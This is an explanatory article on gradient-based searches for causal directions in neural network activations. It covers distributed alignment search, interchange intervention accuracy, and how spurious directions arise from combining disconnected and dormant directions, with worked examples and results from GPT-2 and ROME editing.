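# Spurious solutions in gradient-based searches for causal directions in neural activations

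## How does a gradient search for a causal direction work?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers often propose a simple algorithm for a task, choose one quantity in it, called a causal variable, and look for the part of the network that holds that quantity. The variable might be whether two objects match, or which of two names came first in a sentence. Many studies search using gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks. It adjusts a candidate location bit by bit until changing the network there changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts.

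The search can succeed by finding a direction that the network does not use in that way when it runs without intervention. Such a result is called a spurious solution, though researchers disagree about which results count as spurious.

### Activations and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so activations have lengths and there are angles between them.

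In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, each token (a word or word fragment) has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix to get a wider hidden activation, apply a non-linear function, and then multiply by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the width of the residual stream. The hidden activation affects the rest of the model only through the down-projection.

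Looking for a variable in a single neuron, which is one number in an activation, often fails because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may be spread over many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts instead lie along directions, which may point anywhere in the activation space. A direction is a unit vector v, and the value of an activation h along it is the projection v·h, the sum of h's entries weighted by the entries of v. The hypothesis has a lot of supporting evidence, but it remains an assumption. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no reason to assume in advance that all the information inside them is encoded linearly.

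### Why reading a concept is not enough

The simplest tool for finding a direction is a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the classifier is linear, its weights define a direction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information present in activations.

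A probe shows only that information is present in an activation. Activations contain many by-products of earlier computation, and a classifier can detect any of them, whether or not a later layer uses them.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends only on the most recent bracket still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read how deeply nested each position was from the residual stream with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions it had found did not reduce the models' accuracy. The probe's accuracy could not have predicted this result. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, whereas blocking a random link cut it by 0.014.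 These models had only two layers and one attention head each, and further interventions suggested that the attention layer does use the probed directions to some extent.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that what a probe can read and what affects the answer can differ in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe reads the count accurately from tokens that have no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, some tokens influence the answer even though a probe reads the count from them only weakly. For a probe that detects truthfulness in a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that the features best aligned with the probe's direction need not be those the model uses. Selecting features by how they activate as well as by alignment flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as selecting by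 alignment alone.

So researchers intervene on the activations, for example by deleting a direction and measuring how much worse the model performs, as Elazar and colleagues did in work that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises. Deletion can show that something along the direction matters, but to show that the direction holds a particular variable, a researcher needs to change the variable's value and check whether the output changes to match.

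### Patching

Patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with one from another input. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a language model first processes the source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the activation of one component is stored. The model then processes the base input, "The Colosseum is in", with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

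A patch can also be much narrower than a whole component. To patch along one direction v, write base and source for the two activations and compute

new activation = base + (v·source − v·base)v

This replaces the base's projection onto v with the source's projection. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

A network with two neurons shows why the choice of direction matters. It comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced the search method described below. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

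h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. In this example, the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). The base activation is (−0.34, 0.94), which sums to 0.60, so the output is "false". The source activation is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the output is "true".

Suppose a researcher wants to change only the variable "the first input is 1". Copying the first neuron's value from the source gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the output stays "false", although an algorithm that computes "first and second" would now give "true". The researcher can instead patch along v = (0.94, 0.34). The source's projection onto v is 1 and the base's is 0, so the new activation is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28), which gives "true". The network represents the variable along a direction that combines both neurons, so copying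 a single neuron doesn't transfer it.

### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

The comparison in that example, between a patched network and a patched algorithm, is the core of a theory called causal abstraction. Intervening on the algorithm is easy because all its variables are explicit. We run it on the base input, overwrite one variable with the value it takes on the source input, and finish the computation. The network implements the algorithm if matching interventions have the same effect on both. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends this as a general account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

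Matching interventions are defined using an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation into an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable under study. To intervene, a researcher applies φ to both the base and the source activation, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and applies the inverse of φ to get an activation that the network can process.

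Researchers choose what kind of map φ can be, and any account of implementation depends on that choice. The strictest option in common use is a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. A general invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the space. A non-linear map can bend it, and the consequences are serious enough to need separate treatment. If φ is a rotation and the variable takes up one coordinate, the procedure reduces to the patching formula above, with v as the axis of that coordinate.

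In its strict form the definition demands agreement on every pair of base and source. Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely manage that, so researchers report a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all pairs tested)

With two equally common outputs, guessing already earns about 0.5. An IIA of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of anything.

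### Distributed alignment search

Before 2023, researchers looked for alignments by trying groups of neurons one after another. This misses variables that lie along oblique directions, and it does not scale. For one layer of BERT, a language model with 768 numbers per token, Geiger and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search over groups of 32 neurons would take around 10⁵⁸ seconds. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), instead uses gradient descent over rotations and took 1,105 seconds.

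Their main test was the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study relational reasoning in infants and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, (a, b) and (c, d). The output is true if the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or neither does.

DAS starts from a proposed algorithm. The natural one here computes two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", then checks whether they agree. Suppose the researcher wants to find "left pair equal".

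The search also uses pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source. For example, the base could be (A, A, B, C). Its left pair is equal and its right pair is not, so the output is false. The source could be (D, E, F, F), whose left pair is unequal.

The algorithm then determines the target output. Overwriting "left pair equal" with the source's value makes the left pair count as unequal. The base's right pair is also unequal, so the two relations agree and the output should be true. This base and source are well chosen because the source's own output is false, so a patch that merely carried over the source's answer would fail.

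Training adjusts only the rotation, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. For each pair, the procedure rotates both activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and rotates back. It then runs the rest of the network and measures how far the output is from the target using cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce that penalty. The researcher has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates beforehand, usually by trying several of each.

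Finally, the researcher computes IIA on pairs not used in training. Geiger and colleagues built 640,000 training pairs and 19,200 test pairs for each algorithm they tested on this task.

### What the original experiments found

Geiger and colleagues examined a three-layer network that solved the equality task perfectly, including on objects absent from its training data. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equality variables. The best group of neurons found by trial and error scored 0.60, and the closest neuron-by-neuron version of the learned rotation scored 0.73.

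The perfect score used eight dimensions for each variable, which together make up the whole layer. The scores of 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 0.88 with one may be more informative. In the second layer the best score was 0.67, and in the third it was close to chance. All of these scores are the best of three runs, and the paper's results table reports them for the training pairs, so they measure how well a rotation can fit those pairs more than how well it works on new ones.

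A rival hypothesis is that the network only stores the first object's identity and leaves all comparison for later. DAS should then have found that identity, but its scores for it in the first layer stayed between 0.49 and 0.52. A second search for the identity, confined to the dimensions that held "left pair equal", did no better. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the relation itself, not just the objects, which seems fair on this evidence.

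Their other experiment used a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ by a single word. They proposed an algorithm with two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether one of the differing words entails the other (as "taxi" entails "car"). DAS found a perfect alignment in the ninth layer. They then searched inside the dimensions for word entailment and found that these split almost perfectly into the identity of the first word and the identity of the second, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The dimensions that seemed to store the entailment relation therefore stored the two words instead, which the perfect score alone had not shown.

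Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input. This suggests that a large enough space gives the search some room to find structure that training never put there, though Geiger and colleagues read the result as a reassuring check that DAS does not create new behaviour.

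### Boundless DAS and later use

DAS still needed trial and error only to choose the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed that step with a version called Boundless DAS. It assigns each variable a contiguous range of the rotated coordinates, set by two boundaries. The boundaries start soft, so a coordinate near one is only partly swapped. Gradient descent moves the boundaries while it trains the rotation, and the procedure gradually sharpens them. At test time, each coordinate is either inside a variable's range or outside it.

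Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model of 2023 with seven billion parameters. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then named a price. Alpaca got 85% of such questions right. They compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

| Proposed intermediate variables | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 |
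| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 |
| The mid-point of the price range | 0.70 |
| The price range as a single unit | 0.72 |

Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others, so the boundary checks lead by more than the difference in raw scores. The alignments also held up in new settings. A rotation trained on one price range scored 0.95 on another, and scores fell only slightly when Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the instruction or changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". Each variable needed 5 to 10% of the dimensions. This was good evidence for its time, and the transfer tests are stronger evidence than the headline scores, since a rotation that had only memorised its training setting should have failed them.

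Much recent work uses a simpler version that learns a single direction for each layer and token position and applies the patching formula given above. This version is especially common in studies of grammar. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses questions in which a word such as "who" leaves a gap later in the sentence. The base is a similar sentence without such a word, and the test is whether a patch shifts the model's prediction from "him" to a question mark. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) use DAS on related constructions, the latter across several languages. Outside grammar, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses it to test whether separate cues from numbers and from units drive a model's comparison of quantities.

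### What the objective leaves out

Researchers disagree about what a high IIA shows. Wu and colleagues held that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) similarly takes high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that a gradient search may create a variable instead of locating an existing one. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue more generally that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes what the network does when nobody intervenes on it.

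The reason is visible in the quantity that the search minimises. For a single direction v it is

loss(v) = the sum, over all pairs, of the distance between the network's output on the base after patching along v and the algorithm's output on the base after the same change to its variable

Both outputs come from an intervention. The loss falls whenever the patched network gives the predicted answer, however the patch produces it. The loss has no term for whether the network uses the same mechanism without the patch.

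The only training pairs that leave the network undisturbed are those in which base and source are the same input, and these pairs don't affect which direction the search picks. For such a pair, v·source − v·base is zero for every v, so the patched activation equals the original one. The loss is therefore the same for every direction, and its gradient with respect to v is zero.

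## How can a direction the network does not use pass the test?

Patching along a direction v adds (v·source − v·base)v to the base activation. This can change the output only if the source and the base have different values on v, so that the added term isn't zero, and later layers respond when the activation moves along v. Both conditions hold if the network uses v to carry the variable. But Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that they can also hold for a direction the network does not use, because v can be the sum of two unrelated directions, one that meets the first condition and one that meets the second.

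### Disconnected and dormant directions

A direction is disconnected if no change to the activation's value along it, however large, alters the output. That value may still vary across inputs, and may even track the variable perfectly, so a probe could detect the variable there.

A direction is dormant if swapping its value between the inputs under study barely changes the output, but setting it to some other value would change the output a lot. This usually happens because the value hardly varies among those inputs. Dormancy depends on the inputs, so a direction that is dormant on sentences about two people in a shop could be active on computer code.

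This is roughly like having a gauge that isn't wired to anything and a valve that nobody turns. If someone connects the two, the gauge starts to operate the valve.

### Adding the two together

Let a be a disconnected direction on which the source and the base differ, and let b be a dormant direction. Both are unit vectors, at right angles to each other. Their sum, rescaled to length 1, is

v = (a + b)/√2

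Write D for the difference along a, that is, a·source − a·base. The difference along b is roughly zero, because b is dormant. The difference along v is therefore D/√2, and all of it comes from a. The patch then multiplies this number by v, which contains both a and b:

new activation = base + (D/√2)v = base + (D/2)a + (D/2)b

The term (D/2)a has no effect, because a is disconnected. The term (D/2)b moves the activation along b to a value it does not normally take, and this changes the output.

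Neither direction works alone. Patching along a changes the activation by Da, which does not affect later layers. The source and the base have nearly the same value along b, so patching along b barely changes the activation.

The equal weights are also the most effective ones. We can write any unit-length mix as v = a cos α + b sin α. The source and the base then differ by D cos α along v, and the patch moves the activation along b by

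D cos α sin α = (D/2) sin 2α

A larger share of a in v increases the difference along v but leaves less of v pointing along b. The activation moves farthest along b at α = 45°, an equal mix of a and b, where it moves by half of D. Makelov and colleagues prove this for the average over many pairs, assuming that the value on b is exactly constant. If a stronger effect keeps lowering the loss, a search should end up near an equal mix.

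Larger subspaces can be spurious in the same way. If we add to v directions on which the source and the base agree, the patch stays exactly the same. *Parasite Features* later reported comparable links between unrelated features, using more flexible linear maps.

### A network with three units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number x, multiplies it by the input weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines those using the output weights (0, 2, 1):

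hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network copies its input, apparently through unit three. Unit one also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. Unit two is dormant. It is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

If the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x' = 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A patch that transfers the input's value should change the output from 1 to 5.

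Now suppose we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out unit three. The source's projection onto v is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so the difference is 4/√2. Multiplying this by v gives (2, 2, 0), and the new hidden state is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as if we had patched unit three.

| What we patch | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit three | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
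| Unit one | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit two | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units one and two, each with its own value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the fourth row, patching the whole plane of units one and two has no effect, even though the plane contains v, because unit two receives the source's value, which is 0. The effect appears only when the patch forces the two units to change together.

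A gradient search can easily reach this solution. A mix of units one and two at angle α gives an output of 1 + 4 sin 2α. The output rises from 1 at 0° to 2.4 at 10°, so the search has a slope to follow towards the equal mix.

For this network we can also work out every direction that passes. Patching along v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) changes the output by

(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃)(x' − x)

Here v₁ + v₃ measures how much the inputs differ along v, and 2v₂ + v₃ measures how strongly the output responds to v. The patch gives the right answer for every pair of inputs whenever the product of these two numbers is 1. For unit three they are 1 and 1, and for (1, 1, 0)/√2 they are about 0.71 and 1.41. Infinitely many other directions also qualify, and together they all form a closed loop on the unit sphere if we count v and −v as the same direction. The loss is zero everywhere on the loop, so the search stops at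 whichever point it reaches first. Unit three scores no better than any other direction on the loop.

Even here it is debatable which direction is the real one. Makelov and colleagues point out that the hidden layer can be described in rotated coordinates, with (1, 1, 0)/√2 as one axis. That axis then carries the input to the output, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant. They accept that the labels in this example are artificial, but argue that in a transformer a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, and there is independent evidence that different components do different jobs.

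### Why MLP layers invite this

An MLP's hidden activation reaches the rest of the model only through the down-projection, W. In GPT-2 small, W maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. Every direction in the null space is disconnected. The directions at right angles to the null space make up the row space, and only the part of an activation in the row space affects W's output.

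A spurious solution needs a disconnected direction that also tracks the variable. Suppose an earlier layer writes the variable into the residual stream for a later layer to read. An MLP between the two receives the variable as part of its input, whether or not the MLP uses it. The MLP's first matrix passes the information on, so only the non-linear function could destroy it.

Makelov and colleagues used 1,000 web texts to compare distances and angles between activations before the non-linear function with those afterwards, looking only at the null space. The two were closely related (r² of about 0.8 or higher) in every layer except the first. They also proved that if the relation were exact, any two groups of inputs that a linear classifier can separate before the function would remain separable in the null space. So the null space probably contains a direction that tracks the variable, but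 this isn't guaranteed because the measured relation is only approximate.

The dormant direction exists because W has full rank, which Makelov and colleagues confirmed for all 12 layers. Full rank means that W can produce any vector in the residual stream from some hidden activation, so it maps some hidden direction onto the one that the later layer reads. If the MLP plays no part in the task, it does not normally write to that residual stream direction, so the hidden direction is dormant.

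This argument requires only that the MLP lie between a layer that writes the variable and a layer that reads it, whatever the MLP has learned. Previous studies of language models have often found this arrangement, with most MLPs contributing little to any given task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect almost every MLP in such a position to contain a spurious direction. They support this with measurements and a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

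Directions in the residual stream look safer than directions inside an MLP. A variable can bypass an MLP by staying in the residual stream, so a direction inside the MLP can be dormant while the variable still reaches later layers. Nothing computed earlier at the same token can bypass the residual stream itself. If later layers read the variable from a direction there, the values on that direction must therefore differ between inputs. Makelov and colleagues also found no disconnected direction, meaning one that every later component ignores, at the point they studied in GPT-2 small's residual stream.

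### The row-space test

The same geometry suggests a check. Split v into a part in the null space and a part in the row space:

v = v_null + v_row

Since W sends v_null to zero, patching along v changes the MLP's output by

(v_null·source − v_null·base) W v_row + (v_row·source − v_row·base) W v_row

The term that depends on v_null is suspect because it turns a difference that cannot affect later layers in an ordinary run into a change that does affect them. The row-space test removes v_null and patches only along v_row. If v is the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, most of the effect should disappear. An effect that survives the test is evidence against this kind of spurious solution.

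Makelov and colleagues also compare how widely the inputs spread along v_null and along v_row. They expect v_row to be only approximately dormant in a real network, so a small effect may remain after the removal. The result is a matter of degree, with no fixed threshold for failure.

We can apply the test to the three-unit network by treating units one and two as an MLP's hidden layer and unit three as the residual stream that bypasses it. The down-projection is then (0, 2), so its null space is unit one and its row space is unit two. Removing unit one from v leaves a patch along unit two, which changes nothing. The output stays at 1, so the direction fails the test.

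The outcome depends on how we divide the network into components. If we count all three units as a single layer, the null space of (0, 2, 1) is a plane that includes a direction mixing units two and three, so removing the null-space part of v no longer leaves just unit two. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this version of the network to argue that the test can reject good directions.

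### Why held-out data does not catch the problem

A spurious direction of this kind can also pass on pairs kept out of training. In the three-unit network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

x + 2·(x' − x)/2 = x'

for every x and every x'. It fails on no pair of inputs, old or new.

Both parts of the solution generalize beyond the training examples, so the problem is not overfitting. The disconnected direction tracks the variable on all inputs of the kind under study, and the effect of moving along the dormant direction comes from the network's weights. Testing on held-out pairs uses the same criterion as the training loss, so it does not reveal the problem either.

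Makelov and colleagues designed their main experiment to rule out ordinary overfitting. In it, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. They split 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places evenly between training and testing, and reserved one sentence template for testing. The spurious direction they found in an MLP still had an effect on these new sentences.

Overfitting can add to the problem. When Makelov and colleagues trained on sentences with only two names and one template, the effect was clearly stronger on the training sentences than on new ones. Even so, the search had little success in layers far from those that write and read the variable, so memorising a few examples was not enough to produce a strong effect in every layer. They add in the conference version of the paper that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. Larger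 and more varied training data may therefore weaken spurious directions, but no amount of data would rule out the one in the three-unit network.

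## What did searches for a single direction find in real language models?

The three-unit network shows that spurious directions can exist, but not that a search in a trained language model would find one. Makelov and colleagues were the first to show this, in 2023. They needed a task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out, because when two directions both succeed, you can't tell from a patching score alone which one the model uses.

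### The task and its known circuit

The task was indirect object identification, in which the model must finish a passage such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here Mary. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, ranks that name above the repeated one in about 99% of test sentences.

Wang and colleagues had traced how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Four attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. A second group in layers 9 to 11, the name mover heads, uses the signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang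 and colleagues found no significant contribution from it, which made it a good place to look for a spurious direction.

The causal variable is the position of the repeated name. If the sentence above is the base, the source is the same sentence with "John and Mary" at the start. In the base, the signal shifts the name mover heads' attention away from the second name, John. The source's signal should shift it away from the first name, which in the base is Mary, so a successful patch makes the model answer John. John is the wrong answer to both sentences, so a patch cannot succeed by copying the source's answer.

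Makelov and colleagues measure success with logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. It averages about 3.3, which means odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the right name. Their main measure is the fractional drop in this difference:

drop = 1 − (logit difference with the patch ÷ logit difference without it)

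A drop of 0% means the patch had no effect. At 100%, the model gives both names equal probability, and above 100% it gives the wrong name the higher probability. A negative drop means the patch made the right name more likely relative to the wrong one. The second measure is the share of predictions that the patch flips.

### Two directions at layer 8

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on two activations at the last token, the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream just after layer 8. They also computed a third direction without any search, by taking the gradient of each name mover head's preference for one name over the other with respect to the residual stream, then averaging over heads and sentences. The heads' attention is most sensitive to this gradient direction, so it shows where they read the signal.

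| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
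| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

On a typical sentence, the MLP direction lowers the odds for the right name from 27:1 to about 6:1. This rarely changes the answer, but Makelov and colleagues argue that it is a large effect for a single component. Four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading, so no component should be able to flip the answer alone, though three with effects of this size would together be enough.

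However, copying the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. If the MLP carried the signal, copying everything in it should have transferred the signal. The row-space test also indicates that the direction is spurious, since the effect falls from 46.7% to 13.5% when the null-space part is removed. The row-space part has a length of about 0.75 and the null-space part about 0.65, close to the equal mix that makes a spurious direction most effective. Activations for the two name orders also separate much more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part.

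Even 13.5% probably overstates what the row-space part contributed to the original patch. Patching along that part alone requires rescaling it to length 1, which multiplies its effect by 1/0.75², or about 1.8. If the logit difference changes in proportion to the patch, the row-space part accounted for only about 8 of the original 46.7 points.

Makelov and colleagues also looked at what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the gradient direction. This contribution normally hardly depends on the order of the names, but after the patch it does so strongly and in the opposite sense. The patch therefore makes the MLP send the name mover heads a signal it does not normally send.

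The residual-stream direction needed a different version of the row-space test, because every direction there is readable by some later component. As a proxy, Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads can read when computing where to attend. The direction's projection onto this space has 91% of its length, compared with about half for a random direction. Removing the rest reduces the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The removed part has a small effect by itself, which suggests that other components read it.

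The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction. Identical directions score 1, and two random directions in this space would score about 0.03. When the names were swapped, the only attention heads or MLPs whose output changed along this direction were the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the signal.

Together these checks make a convincing case that DAS found the position signal in the residual stream and a spurious direction in the MLP. But most of them rely on prior knowledge of the circuit. For a task with no known circuit, a researcher could still compare the direction with the whole activation and run the row-space test inside an MLP, but would not know which heads should write or read the variable.

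### Random weights and larger subspaces

The layer 8 MLP might matter for the task in some way that Wang and colleagues missed. To guard against this, Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights and scaled its outputs to be about as large as the real one's. They fed it the real input and trained a DAS direction on its hidden activation. They kept the real MLP in place so that the model would still produce sensible text, and added only the change that the patch made to the random MLP's output.

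With random weights in the MLP, the search found a direction that lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the real MLP. Random weights cannot have learned a role in the task, so DAS would have succeeded at this location whether or not the real MLP has one. A high score there is therefore no evidence that the real MLP plays a part, though the result doesn't prove that it plays none.

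The MLP might represent name position in many dimensions, which one direction would capture badly, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100-dimensional subspaces. In the MLP, the drop rose to 62%, with 13% of predictions flipped. They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and patched all 200 directions together. This patch still covers the whole original subspace, but it lets the two parts take their own values from the source, as when we patched units one and two separately in the three-unit network. In the MLP, the drop fell to 17% and the flips to 2%. The same procedure changed little in the residual stream, where the drop went from 190% to 200% and the flips from 89% to 86%.

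Even the overfitted searches on only two names, described in the previous section, had effects that matched the circuit's location. The effects were greatest in layer 8 and high in neighbouring layers, where some of the heads that write or read the signal are.

### Facts in GPT-2 XL

The second demonstration concerns factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family with 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model recalls correctly, covering eight relations, such as which city a landmark is in. For each pair, they searched an MLP's hidden activation for a direction that, when patched, would make the model give the second fact's answer for the first fact's subject, for example the second landmark's city for the first landmark. They patched at the last token of the subject's name, where earlier research had found that models retrieve the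 fact.

Patching along the directions often changed the model's answer. The effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues kept only the row-space part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation made a negligible difference. This contrast is sharper than in GPT-2 small. In the conference version, the difference between the two landmarks' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the row-space part. So most of the difference between the landmarks along these directions could not have affected the MLP's output in an ordinary run.

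This is weaker evidence about DAS than the name experiment, because a direction fitted to a single pair of facts only has to work for that pair, whereas the direction in GPT-2 small also worked on new names, objects and places. The results do show that, in many layers of GPT-2 XL, it could be wrong to conclude from a successful patch that the model stores the fact there.

### Why fact edits work in unexpected layers

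The same reasoning applies to a method for changing what a model knows. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, rewrites a fact by changing the down-projection W of one MLP. The new matrix is W + pqᵀ, where p and q are vectors. For any hidden activation x, the edit adds

(q·x)p

to the MLP's output. The vector q picks out the subject, for example the Eiffel Tower, and p pushes the model towards the new answer, for example Rome. ROME chooses them so that the subject's activation yields the desired output while other activations change as little as possible.

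A patch along a direction v has almost the same form. It adds

(v·source − v·base)Wv

to the MLP's output. We can turn any such patch into an edit by setting p equal to this whole expression and choosing any q for which q·base = 1. At the patched token, the edit then adds (q·base)p = p, exactly what the patch added. An edit is permanent and also acts on every other token, so it could have had side effects that spoil the new answer. Makelov and colleagues tested this on their fact patches and found negligible differences.

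They also did the reverse, looking for a change along one direction that imitates a given ROME edit. An ordinary patch could not feasibly match the edit exactly, partly because v must have length 1 while p and q can have any length, so they used a related intervention that replaces x with x − (v·x)v and allows v to have any length. This adds −(v·x)Wv to the MLP's output, and that term has to match the edit's (q·x)p. For Wv to point along p, the row-space part of v must point in one particular direction. W maps the null-space part to zero, so they could choose that part to make v·x rise and fall with q·x as closely as possible. As in a spurious direction, one part of v responds to the subject and the other produces the new answer.

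In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this imitation raised the probability of the new answer and disturbed the model overall about as much as ROME did. Without the null-space part, every score was below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model becomes certain of the new answer.

This helps to explain why ROME can succeed in layers where localisation tests suggest that the model does not store the fact, a puzzle that Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. An edit requires an activation that identifies the subject and a matrix through which the layer can write the new answer. Many MLPs have both, and the edit itself creates the link between them, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer held the old fact.

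Makelov and colleagues don't regard such edits as spurious in themselves, since an edit is meant to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. The close match with ROME holds only for a range of layers, and they did not check whether the two interventions affect related facts in the same way. Their account explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, but it cannot show that any particular layer lacks the fact.

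### How common should such directions be?

Two tasks in two related models are limited evidence for a general warning. The warning therefore relies heavily on the previous section's argument that almost every unused MLP between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it contains a spurious direction. One step in that argument is that the MLP's hidden activation carries the variable as a by-product.

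Makelov and colleagues tested this step on GPT-2 small using ordinary web text. They chose random directions in the residual stream and tried to predict an activation's projection onto each direction from the hidden activation of the next MLP. A linear model explained 71% of the variance on average. In a second test, they added or subtracted a small random vector before the MLP and trained a classifier to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 87% of the time when the vector was one hundredth as long as the residual stream activation, and 99.6% of the time when it was one tenth as long. The MLPs evidently preserve a lot of information that the model may not use.

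These tests used the whole hidden activation, but a spurious direction can exist only if the information survives in the null space. The evidence that it does is the approximate match of distances and angles described earlier, which held in every layer but the first. The argument is also only about whether a suitable direction exists. The strength of its effect depends on how far apart the inputs lie in the null space and how strongly later components respond. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller than that of changing the variable itself.

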